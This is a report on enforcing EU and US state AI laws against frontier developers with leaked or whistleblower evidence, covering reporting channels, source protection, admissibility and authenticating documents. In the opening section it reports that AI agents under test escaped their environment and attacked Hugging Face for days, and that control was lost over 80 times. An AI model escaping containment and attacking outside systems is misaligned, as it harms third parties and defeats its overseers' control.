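# Enforcing AI rules on developers with leaked or whistleblower evidence

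## Why AI rules depend on inside evidence, and who can impose sanctions

Enforcing AI rules with inside evidence means using a company's own records, or the accounts of people who work there, to show that it has broken an AI law. Competition authorities and financial regulators have worked this way for decades, but the practice is new in AI because the laws are new. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products) since August 2025. California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws place their heaviest duties on "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

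### Duties that leave no trace outside the company

A developer that skips a safety test leaves no evidence comparable to the waste a factory dumps in a river, because the model on sale behaves the same way whether or not anyone tested it first. Breaches of most of the new duties are similarly hard to see. According to a July 2026 summary by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the duties are largely procedural. Developers must write a safety framework and follow it, assess the risk of catastrophe before release, report serious incidents on time, and make no misleading statements about any of this.

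Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework. Its promises are then legally binding, and the developer can be fined for breaking them. Anyone can read the framework, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether staff follow it. In Europe, the public may not even see the promises. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the AI Act, send their framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. They publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

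Risk assessments are even harder to check. A developer in California must publish a summary of its assessment with each new frontier model, but the company writes that summary itself. For models it uses only internally, it sends summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature exempted those summaries, incident reports and employees' reports from the public-records law.

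Outsiders can't tell whether a developer had no incidents or failed to report one. Late reports are also hard to spot. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, and only internal logs and messages can establish the date of discovery. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so to prove that a false statement broke the law, the state needs evidence of what the company knew.

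The best-known AI incident of 2026, by contrast, came to light because its victim noticed it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* records OpenAI's position that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. An untested model that has not yet caused harm has no victim to complain. The attack did not trigger the reporting duty either, because the state held that it fell below SB 53's threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

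*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended both independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, people with inside access who report suspected wrongdoing. An evaluator can measure what a model does today, but the evidence of whether a developer ran a particular test in the past is with its staff and in their files. Illinois comes closest to providing an outside check on what developers did. Its SB 315 will require a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer followed its own procedures, but only from 1 January 2028, and the auditor will work from material that the developer supplies.

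### Who can punish a breach

Several authorities could act on a leaked safety memo, and the financial penalties they could impose vary greatly. The table shows the situation as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who enforces it | Conduct it covers | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose AI models | European Commission, through the AI Office | Failures to document models, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, or to answer the Commission properly | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
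| California SB 53 | State Attorney General only, by suing | Breach of the company's own framework, missing documents or incident reports, misleading statements | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State Attorney General | Much as SB 53, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to SB 53, according to METR | In force from 1 January 2027 |
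| California Unfair Competition Law | State Attorney General and some local prosecutors | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | In force |
| US securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission | Misleading investors | A fixed sum per violation, or the gross gain if larger | In force |

The European fine is the only one in the table that rises with the size of the company. The €15 million floor matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million; above that, the percentage applies. Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, also requires the Commission to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It also covers giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a developer can commit a second infringement by concealing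 a skipped test.

A recent round of amendments left this regime in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, a package now in force that postpones many duties for "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and enlarges the AI Office's role. The package did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement against their developers began on 2 August. The Commission's *Article 101* page, which carries the text as amended to 27 July 2026, still sets the ceiling on fines at 3%.

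The EU AI Office needs enough staff to use its legal powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small for its task, and cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed supervisor cannot audit every developer, so a specific tip is more useful to it.

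The Commission decides on a fine itself, and the company may then go to court. Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General has to go to court first. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* provides that the state recovers the penalty in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General", so no whistleblower or competitor can sue for it. California's penalties are also smaller. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, and that amount is negligible for a company with a turnover in the billions unless there are many violations.

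This may be why enforcement has so far relied more on general law. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, it used the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the penalty sought as $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 such penalties to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But California courts have some latitude in counting violations, and the state is also seeking the profits from the alleged misconduct and orders changing how OpenAI works, which could matter far more to the company than any penalty. OpenAI's spokesperson told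 the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

According to a legal note on Mondaq, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has also acted without waiting for the RAISE Act, publicly calling on insiders at AI companies to file confidential complaints. The note lists the laws she can already use, including the state's data-security statute and the federal law against computer hacking.

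Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption, but Congress has passed no law that does so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has since tried other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A wider body announced on 5 November 2026 has absorbed the task force's work, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, proposed a statement in July that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

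The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would in its original form stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain. On 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and keep stricter ones. The full text was still to come, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Republican sponsor had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Democrats will control both chambers from January. Even the original version would have spared laws that apply to business generally, so a consumer-protection case built on a leaked memo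 could probably go ahead under either version.

### How inside evidence gets out

A leaked document is an internal record that reached a regulator or the press without the company's permission. How it got there affects almost everything an authority can do with it.

When an employee gives a memo to a journalist, the regulator may see only the published extracts. The journalist will usually protect the source, so nobody is available to explain an abbreviation or say who attended a meeting. An employee who goes directly to the regulator can answer such questions, sometimes for months, and may have useful information even without documents. The AI Office now runs an online tool for direct reports, and the law generally protects people who report this way from retaliation more strongly than it protects those who talk to the press.

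A company may also disclose the facts itself. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and it later told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. There is little doubt about where such evidence came from, but the company chooses what to include. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

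Stolen data comes from someone with no right to access it, such as a hacker who copies a mail server and posts the contents. The thief may have altered files or may be working for a rival or a foreign state, and whether an authority may use the material is a separate legal question. Stolen data can also be hard to distinguish from a leak. If a thief sends a memo to a newspaper from an anonymous account, posing as a worried employee, a regulator who reads the story cannot tell whether the memo was stolen or leaked.

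No authority appears to have sanctioned an AI developer under an AI-specific law on the basis of leaked evidence. By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models had become public. The Commission had sent formal requests for information, the first in late August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It was also considering formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that might open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Both companies had themselves disclosed the incidents behind these possible cases. How a court will treat a leaked safety memo therefore has to be inferred from older fields, such as competition law, where leaks and informants have a long record.

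### One memo, three questions

In a hypothetical case, a developer with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU that is powerful enough to carry the heaviest duties. Its safety assessment describes a series of tests and concludes that the risks are acceptable. According to a leaked copy of an internal memo, however, a manager signed off the assessment although nobody had run the tests. The Commission could fine the company at most €300 million for the breach, which is 3% of its turnover.

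Someone has to authenticate the memo by establishing that a person at the company wrote it around the date it bears and that nobody has changed it since. Authentication concerns only the document itself.

A genuine memo saying that a company skipped tests may still not show a breach. Its author may have been wrong, perhaps because another team ran the tests and filed the results elsewhere. The memo may concern an early draft that the company later replaced. Or the law may not have required the tests. Skipping them would then have been careless and possibly dishonest, but the Commission would need to find a different infringement, such as supplying misleading information.

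Officials at the AI Office may be certain that the tests never took place and still lack evidence that they can put to the company and defend before a judge, particularly if the only person able to confirm the memo will not come forward. They also have to show intent or negligence, and a one-page memo may contain no evidence of either.

Every word of a leaked memo may be true even if the memo is not strictly authentic, for example because the employee retyped it before sending it to remove marks that would identify the copy. The company's own test logs, if the AI Office can get them, may also prove the breach without the memo.

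## Receiving the material, protecting the source and checking that it may be used

The memo in the invented case could reach the AI Office from a safety engineer, a journalist or an anonymous stranger. Before judging whether it is genuine, officials have to preserve the file, avoid exposing whoever sent it, and check that they may lawfully use it. They could make mistakes at this stage that they can't undo.

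### Where insiders can report

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, anyone professionally connected to a developer of general-purpose models can send a report and documents anonymously, in any EU language. The source can then use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer officials' questions while remaining anonymous.

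According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, contractors, shareholders and board members are among those who can use the tool. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. It reports what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026).

The Office runs two other channels, and neither is anonymous. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, and the other channel is only for companies that build products on someone else's model (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page directs insiders who want anonymity to the whistleblower tool.

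On 17 September 2026, the New York Attorney General called on workers to report unsafe activity at AI firms (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). They report through a secure portal that Mondaq describes as confidential. Confidentiality protects a source less than anonymity does, because officials know the person's name and have to keep it safe, but it also lets them check the person's job and perhaps call them as a witness. Two months after the call, the Attorney General set up a specialist AI unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

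The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays sources 10 to 30% of the sanction that results from their tip, according to Beri and Baker (2026), *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. A source can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, but must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics whom Beri and Baker cite think its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small for that volume. The SEC would also have no interest in a skipped safety test unless the developer had misled investors about it.

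The Justice Department also has a reward programme. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) notes that the department pays only for information it did not already have, which encourages employees to report to it before they tell their own company. The AI Act and SB 53 offer no reward.

If a newspaper publishes the memo first, the developer learns of the leak at the same time as officials. The regulator should save the published page and ask the journalist for the original file, though most journalists will refuse. It also needs to move quickly, because people at the company now have a reason to alter or delete the test records.

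### What to record on arrival

Before anyone opens the file, the official who receives it should record exactly when and how it arrived, noting for example the inbox's case number, a USB stick in the post or the address of a news page. Officials should then compute the file's hash, a short string of characters that a standard program derives from its contents. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, so officials can show years later that the file in evidence is the one that arrived. They then lock the original away, work on copies and log everyone who handles either.

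The log should also record the source's account of how they got the memo and whether they had spoken to any official before taking it. Prior contact with an official can decide whether a court admits the document.

Officials should keep the source's name and messages in a separate register that the case team can't open. The file may also identify the source, because word processors store the name of the person who last saved a document, and a company can give each reader a copy with slightly different spacing or wording. Officials should therefore not show the file to outsiders or upload it to an online service. If they have to circulate it, they can retype it and leave the original untouched.

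### What protects the source

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Until then, as Pingen explains, sources depended mainly on the AI Office keeping their identity confidential. The Directive, which each member state has to write into its own law, protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their report was true, even if it turns out to be wrong. It forbids dismissal, demotion and other reprisals. If an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for a different reason. Anonymous sources whom the company later identifies have the same rights.

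The Directive gives less protection to people who go to the press. It generally protects them only if an earlier report to the authorities led to no proper action in time, or if they had good reason to fear retaliation, a cover-up or an imminent danger to the public. An employee who sends the memo straight to a newspaper may therefore have no protection. It is also unclear whether the Directive would help an engineer in San Francisco employed under Californian law, which matters because the largest developers have most of their staff in the United States.

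California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It protects warnings of danger only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) fairly criticise this limit in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. But SB 53 also protects employees who report a breach of SB 53 itself, so someone reporting that the company had skipped a test promised in its published framework would not need to show any danger.

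SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who came across the memo would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency. SB 53's list of recipients does not include the EU's AI Office, so a Californian engineer who sends the memo to Brussels can't count on that law for protection.

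An early version of New York's RAISE Act contained an anti-retaliation section, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists no such section among the final law's provisions. New York's labour law provides much of the missing protection, since it covers workers who report either a suspected breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Most other states protect only reports of broken laws. A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's "imperfect law" the best that any state offers.

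The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. It offers no reward. Sayidali and colleagues prefer its approach to California's because an employee could report a substantial and specific danger without identifying a broken law. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

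The bill is partly a response to contracts. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, mentions severance and non-disclosure agreements that allegedly discourage staff from talking to the federal government. In the best-known case, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million in equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

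Even under a good statute, an employee can struggle to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

Beri and Baker tried to measure how common retaliation is. They drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, and searched press reports and interviews for 58 facts about each. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67% of them, and 20 to 30% lost their jobs unjustly, with the ranges reflecting cases where the facts were unclear. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the lists contain famous people whose reports succeeded, so anonymous sources are surely more common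 than this sample suggests.

They also found that half of the whistleblowers first complained inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. By the time someone who complained internally writes to the AI Office, a manager may already know who is unhappy about the tests. An anonymous inbox can then do little to hide the source's identity, so officials should ask early whether the source has raised the matter at work.

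### How developers trace a leak

A developer can look for the source without the regulator's help. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by the news site The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security staff reportedly feed the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. It lists the files or channels that contain the published information and who had access to them. Whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way is unclear.

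On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers. A spokesperson said they had broken the company's rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the three worked on safety and had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reports that the organisation was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. Neither its name nor the material is public. If the *Journal*'s account is right, the choice of recipient matters legally, because outside safety organisations are not on SB 53's list of recipients.

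A regulator can also expose its source by accident. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, sent the Commission internal documents about the company's sales practices. During the investigation, Commission officials gave Roche copies of some of them, and Roche used these to identify Adams. Swiss police arrested him at the end of 1974, and a Swiss court later convicted him of economic espionage. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses. Adams bore the other half partly because he had not warned officials that the documents could identify him.

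In the invented case, suppose four people received the memo. If the AI Office's first letter quotes a sentence from it, the developer has only four people to question. A safer letter would ask for the test logs behind the whole assessment, as a routine check might. The Commission is entitled to leave the memo out of its letter. In *Dalmine*, a 2004 cartel judgment, the EU's Court of First Instance held that the Commission need not tell a company what evidence it already has when it requests information. The court reasoned that the company could otherwise work out what it could still hide, but the rule also protects sources.

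### Why a regulator should also check without a tip

Careful wording does not help if the check itself gives the source away. If the AI Office contacts developers only after a tip, any developer that receives a letter knows that someone has talked. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models this problem with a regulator, a company that may break the rules, and an insider who sees whether it does. Nobody can verify the insider's report, and the company never sees it, only whether the regulator intervenes.

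The game has four steps:

1. The regulator fixes how likely it is to inspect after a report, and how likely after no report.
2. The company decides whether to break the rules, and may threaten the insider with punishment if inspectors come.
3. The insider decides whether to report.
4. The regulator inspects or does not, and the company carries out its threat if it does.

If the regulator inspects only after receiving a report, an inspection proves that the insider talked. The company can therefore keep the insider quiet with a serious threat, which it never has to carry out because no inspectors come. The regulator receives no reports and may conclude that the company is behaving well.

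If inspectors sometimes come without a report, an inspection no longer proves that the insider talked. The company's threat to punish the insider after an inspection also becomes harder to maintain, because it will sometimes have to punish an employee who said nothing or show that the threat was empty.

In an invented example of the effect, 100 developers each have one insider, and 20 of those insiders have sent a report.

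| The regulator inspects | Inspections | Chance that an inspected developer has an informant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers with a report, no others | 10 | 100% |
| 10 with a report, 10 without | 20 | 50% |
| 20 with a report, 10 without | 30 | 67% |
| 20 with a report, 20 without | 40 | 50% |

A regulator that gains staff will be tempted to assign them all to tips, as in the third row, which makes its informants easier to identify. If it doubles both kinds of inspection instead, as in the fourth row, informants are no more exposed than before. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend getting people to report first, then increasing enforcement while holding constant what an inspection reveals about whether someone reported. Threatening to punish insiders still costs developers money in the fourth row, because one in four developers without a report gets an inspection. If punishing an insider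 costs a developer €2 million in legal fees, severance and lost work, the threat costs it €500,000 on average, even when nobody has reported anything.

Half of the inspections in the fourth row go to developers about whom nobody has complained. For a small AI Office, that would waste a lot of work if each inspection were a full investigation. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so the Office could send all of them the same request for test logs once a year without revealing which of them someone had complained about. Follow-up questions to one company would still attract suspicion. The model also assumes that the company learns only from the inspection. A developer that already knows who received the memo, or who complained about the tests in a meeting, could identify the source much more easily.

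### Using leaked material in Europe

EU courts follow the principle of free evaluation of evidence, under which they judge any document by its reliability. They do not exclude evidence just because its origin is doubtful. The leading cases come from competition law, where the Commission has much the same role as under the AI Act, so judges would probably apply the same principle in AI Act cases.

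*Dalmine SpA v Commission of the European Communities* (Court of First Instance, 2004) arose after the Commission fined several steel tube makers for dividing up markets. The Commission's evidence included a document about the "sharing key" for those markets, and it refused to name the informant who had supplied it. Dalmine, an Italian manufacturer, asked the court to exclude the document, arguing that it could not defend itself against evidence with no known author or source.

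The judges refused to exclude the document. They held that reliability is the only criterion. They also held that the Commission may need to keep its informants anonymous and does not have to discard their evidence when it does. Dalmine's complaints could still affect how much weight the document carried. The ruling means that the AI Office can put an engineer's memo in the file without naming the engineer.

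Evidence that another authority gathered for a different purpose is usually admissible too. In the bananas cartel case, the Italian tax police had seized an employee's notes during a tax investigation, which later reached the Commission. The importers objected that tax evidence could not be used in a cartel case. The General Court rejected the argument in 2015, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2017. Italian law governed whether the Italian authorities could pass the notes on, and no Italian court had found that they could not.

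In *Goldfish* (2016), a case about North Sea shrimp, the Commission searched a trader's premises and found telephone calls with competitors that the trader had secretly recorded. The General Court let the Commission use the recordings, even if the trader had broken the law by making them. The Commission had not made or ordered the recordings, and its search was lawful. The accused companies could listen to the recordings and respond, and the Commission had other evidence.

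An engineer who forwards a memo from their own mailbox is in a much better position than that trader, because they were entitled to read it. A memo stolen by a hacker is harder to use, but *Goldfish* suggests that the AI Office could still do so if the Office had no part in the theft, gave the developer a chance to respond and did not rely on the memo alone. Separately, the Whistleblower Directive shields sources from liability for obtaining information, unless they committed a distinct crime, such as hacking, to get it.

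### Using leaked material in the United States

American law reaches a similar result on different grounds. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches restrains only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company dismissed a manager, J. C. McDowell, and its agents then broke into his office safe and desk and took his private papers. The papers later reached the Justice Department. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to keep and use them because no official had taken part in the theft.

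The Court set a limit on this private-search rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Officials may look at what the private person has already examined, but going significantly further counts as a new search. If an engineer hands over the memo and a laptop full of unread files, the state can read the memo but should get a warrant or use a formal demand for the rest.

A judge also has to let the memo into evidence. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a document must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the document is what that side claims. This standard is easy to meet, and the jury can still reject the document. An engineer could meet it by testifying that they received the memo from their manager on a certain date. Without a witness, the state can point to details in the memo that only an insider would know, or get the developer's own copy.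 Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person compare hash values and certify that a file is an exact copy, which is another reason to compute the hash on the first day. These are federal rules, but California would enforce SB 53 in its own courts, where the Evidence Code sets much the same test.

The next obstacle is that American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. An employee's statement about their own work, made while they had the job, is not hearsay when the other side uses it against the employer. The memo would therefore be admissible if the state could show that an employee wrote it. If the author was repeating a colleague, the colleague's statement must also qualify.

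Agencies that hold their own hearings can apply looser evidence rules than courts. Federal law lets them admit almost any relevant document, and in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971) the Supreme Court held that written medical reports could support a decision on disability benefits even though they were hearsay.

This freedom helps little in AI cases, because the Attorneys General of California and New York have to prove their cases in court. The SEC lost most of the advantage in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that a defendant facing civil penalties for fraud is entitled to a jury. New York's new AI oversight office is a small exception, since it can impose penalties of $1,000 a day after a hearing, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. But that power covers only the statement in which a large developer identifies itself and its owners.

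A developer may respond to a leak by accusing the source of stealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety organisations, and it does not excuse breaking into a system. The EU's AI Office is not an American authority, so an American engineer who sends it the memo probably falls outside the immunity too. Sending a copy to a lawyer or an American authority first would be safer.

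### Legally privileged pages

An insider who copies a whole folder may also copy a letter from the developer's lawyers. Legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret, belongs to the company, and an engineer normally cannot give it up. If investigators read the letter, the developer will argue that everything the investigators did afterwards was based on it.

An official who sees that a page may contain legal advice should immediately stop reading, note which pages they have seen and pass the file to someone outside the case. That person removes any pages that may be privileged and gives the rest to the investigators. If the developer and the regulator disagree about a page, a judge or another independent person decides, and the investigators see it only if the privilege claim fails. American prosecutors call the separate reviewers a filter team. Some courts object to filter teams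 because the reviewers still work for the side that wants the documents. Using an outside reviewer avoids that objection.

A leaked document may be privileged in the United States but not in the EU. If a developer's in-house lawyer warned that the safety assessment was false, an American court would normally treat the warning as privileged, unless the company had sought the advice in order to commit a fraud. In Commission competition cases, the Court of Justice protects only advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, and it confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that this excludes in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could read a warning that the Californian Attorney General could not. An authority that receives leaked documents from abroad should therefore check them again for privilege under its own rules.

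### If the regulator encouraged the taking

Most rulings that allow leaked evidence depend on the authority having had no part in obtaining it. In the United States, an employee who searches company files at an official's request may become an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment then applies as if the official had done the searching. Courts commonly ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the employee meant to help the authorities. A court might still admit the evidence in a civil case, but the developer would have a serious new argument for excluding it.

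The European Commission must itself comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private communications. In *WebMindLicenses* (2015), a Hungarian tax case, the Court of Justice held that judges must disregard evidence that the authorities obtained in breach of the Charter. *Goldfish* would not help the Commission if it had committed such a breach, because the General Court relied on the Commission having had nothing to do with the recordings in that case.

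Officials can safely explain how to use the inbox, accept what a source already has and ask what it means. They should not ask the source to go back for the test logs, even if the source offers. The risk of doing so is highest with the two-way inbox, where a helpful engineer and a curious official may exchange messages for weeks. A question such as "do the logs still exist?" can easily sound like a request for a copy. The Office can demand the logs from the developer in its own name, and the record of its messages with the source will show that it never asked the source for them.

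## Judging whether an unverified document is genuine

Officials who have preserved the memo and checked that they may use it still don't know whether it is real. Before using any legal power, they can examine the file, compare its contents with public records and question the source. Most of these checks are better at catching a careless forger than at proving that a document is genuine. It makes sense to start with checks that nobody outside the office will notice and leave any contact with the developer until last.

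### What the file can show

A Word or PDF file usually carries metadata, such as the author's name, the software that produced the file, and when it was created and last saved. Officials should look for contradictions. If a memo is dated March but its file was created in June, they need an explanation, though it may be innocent. For example, an engineer who exports a memo to PDF before sending it gives the new file a new creation date. Matching dates prove little, because anyone can edit these fields with free software. A photograph of a screen carries no metadata from the original file.

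The hash that officials computed on the first day shows only that the file has not changed since it arrived. If another person sends a copy with the same hash, the two files are identical and so have a common origin, which could be the developer or a forger.

An email can provide stronger evidence because many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The server computes a hash of the message body, then signs that hash and headers such as the sender, subject and date with a private key that only the company should hold. The company publishes the matching public key in the internet's address records, so an official with the complete email file can recompute the hash and test the signature. A valid signature means that a server with the company's key sent the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since, which normally include attachments.

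In 2016, WikiLeaks published the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The campaign suggested that some might be doctored, but the security researcher Robert Graham tested the DKIM signature on a disputed message and found it valid.

A valid server signature on an email does not show who typed the message or whether its contents are true. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because some servers do not sign mail sent within the company, such as a memo to four colleagues. Forwarding an email in the usual way also creates a new message without the original signature, so the source has to attach the original email as a file. Companies change their signing keys from time to time, and once the old public key is no longer published, officials need an archived copy to check the signature.

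### Whether the contents fit the company

Officials can compare the memo's layout, team names, job titles and vocabulary with documents they know to be genuine, such as court exhibits, but a forger can study the same documents. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report released with the models, OpenAI (2025) named the internal group that reviews its test results and the risk categories that the group uses. A forger who had read the system card could use all these terms correctly in a fake memo.

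Details that were not public when the memo arrived are much better evidence. If the memo mentions a committee that the developer first names in public two months later, the AI Office's dated record of receipt proves that the source knew about the committee before outsiders did.

Officials can also detect a forgery by checking its dates. The manager who signed off an assessment must have held that job on the day, and the model must already have existed. In 2017, investigators working for Pakistan's Supreme Court concluded that the prime minister's daughter, Maryam Nawaz, had submitted false declarations. The papers were dated February 2006 but set in Calibri, a typeface that did not go on general sale until 2007. Her defenders replied that Microsoft had already released test versions of it, and a court acquitted her in 2022. An impossible date is nearly decisive evidence of forgery, but only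 if officials are sure it is impossible. Correct dates are weak evidence that a document is genuine, because a forger can look them up.

### What the source and other insiders know

Officials can use the AI Office's inbox to ask even an anonymous source where the memo came from, who else received it and what an unexplained abbreviation means. The best questions have answers that officials can check only after they get the developer's records. Good answers show that the source works where they claim to, but not that the memo is real, because a disgruntled insider is also the person best placed to forge one.

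A second insider's account helps a great deal in judging whether a document is genuine, provided their knowledge doesn't come from the same file or the same person. Someone who was in the room when the manager agreed to skip the tests is an independent source, but a colleague who knows about it only because the engineer forwarded them the memo is not, however honest they are. Officials should therefore ask what a person saw, and when, before mentioning the memo. This also avoids revealing that they have it.

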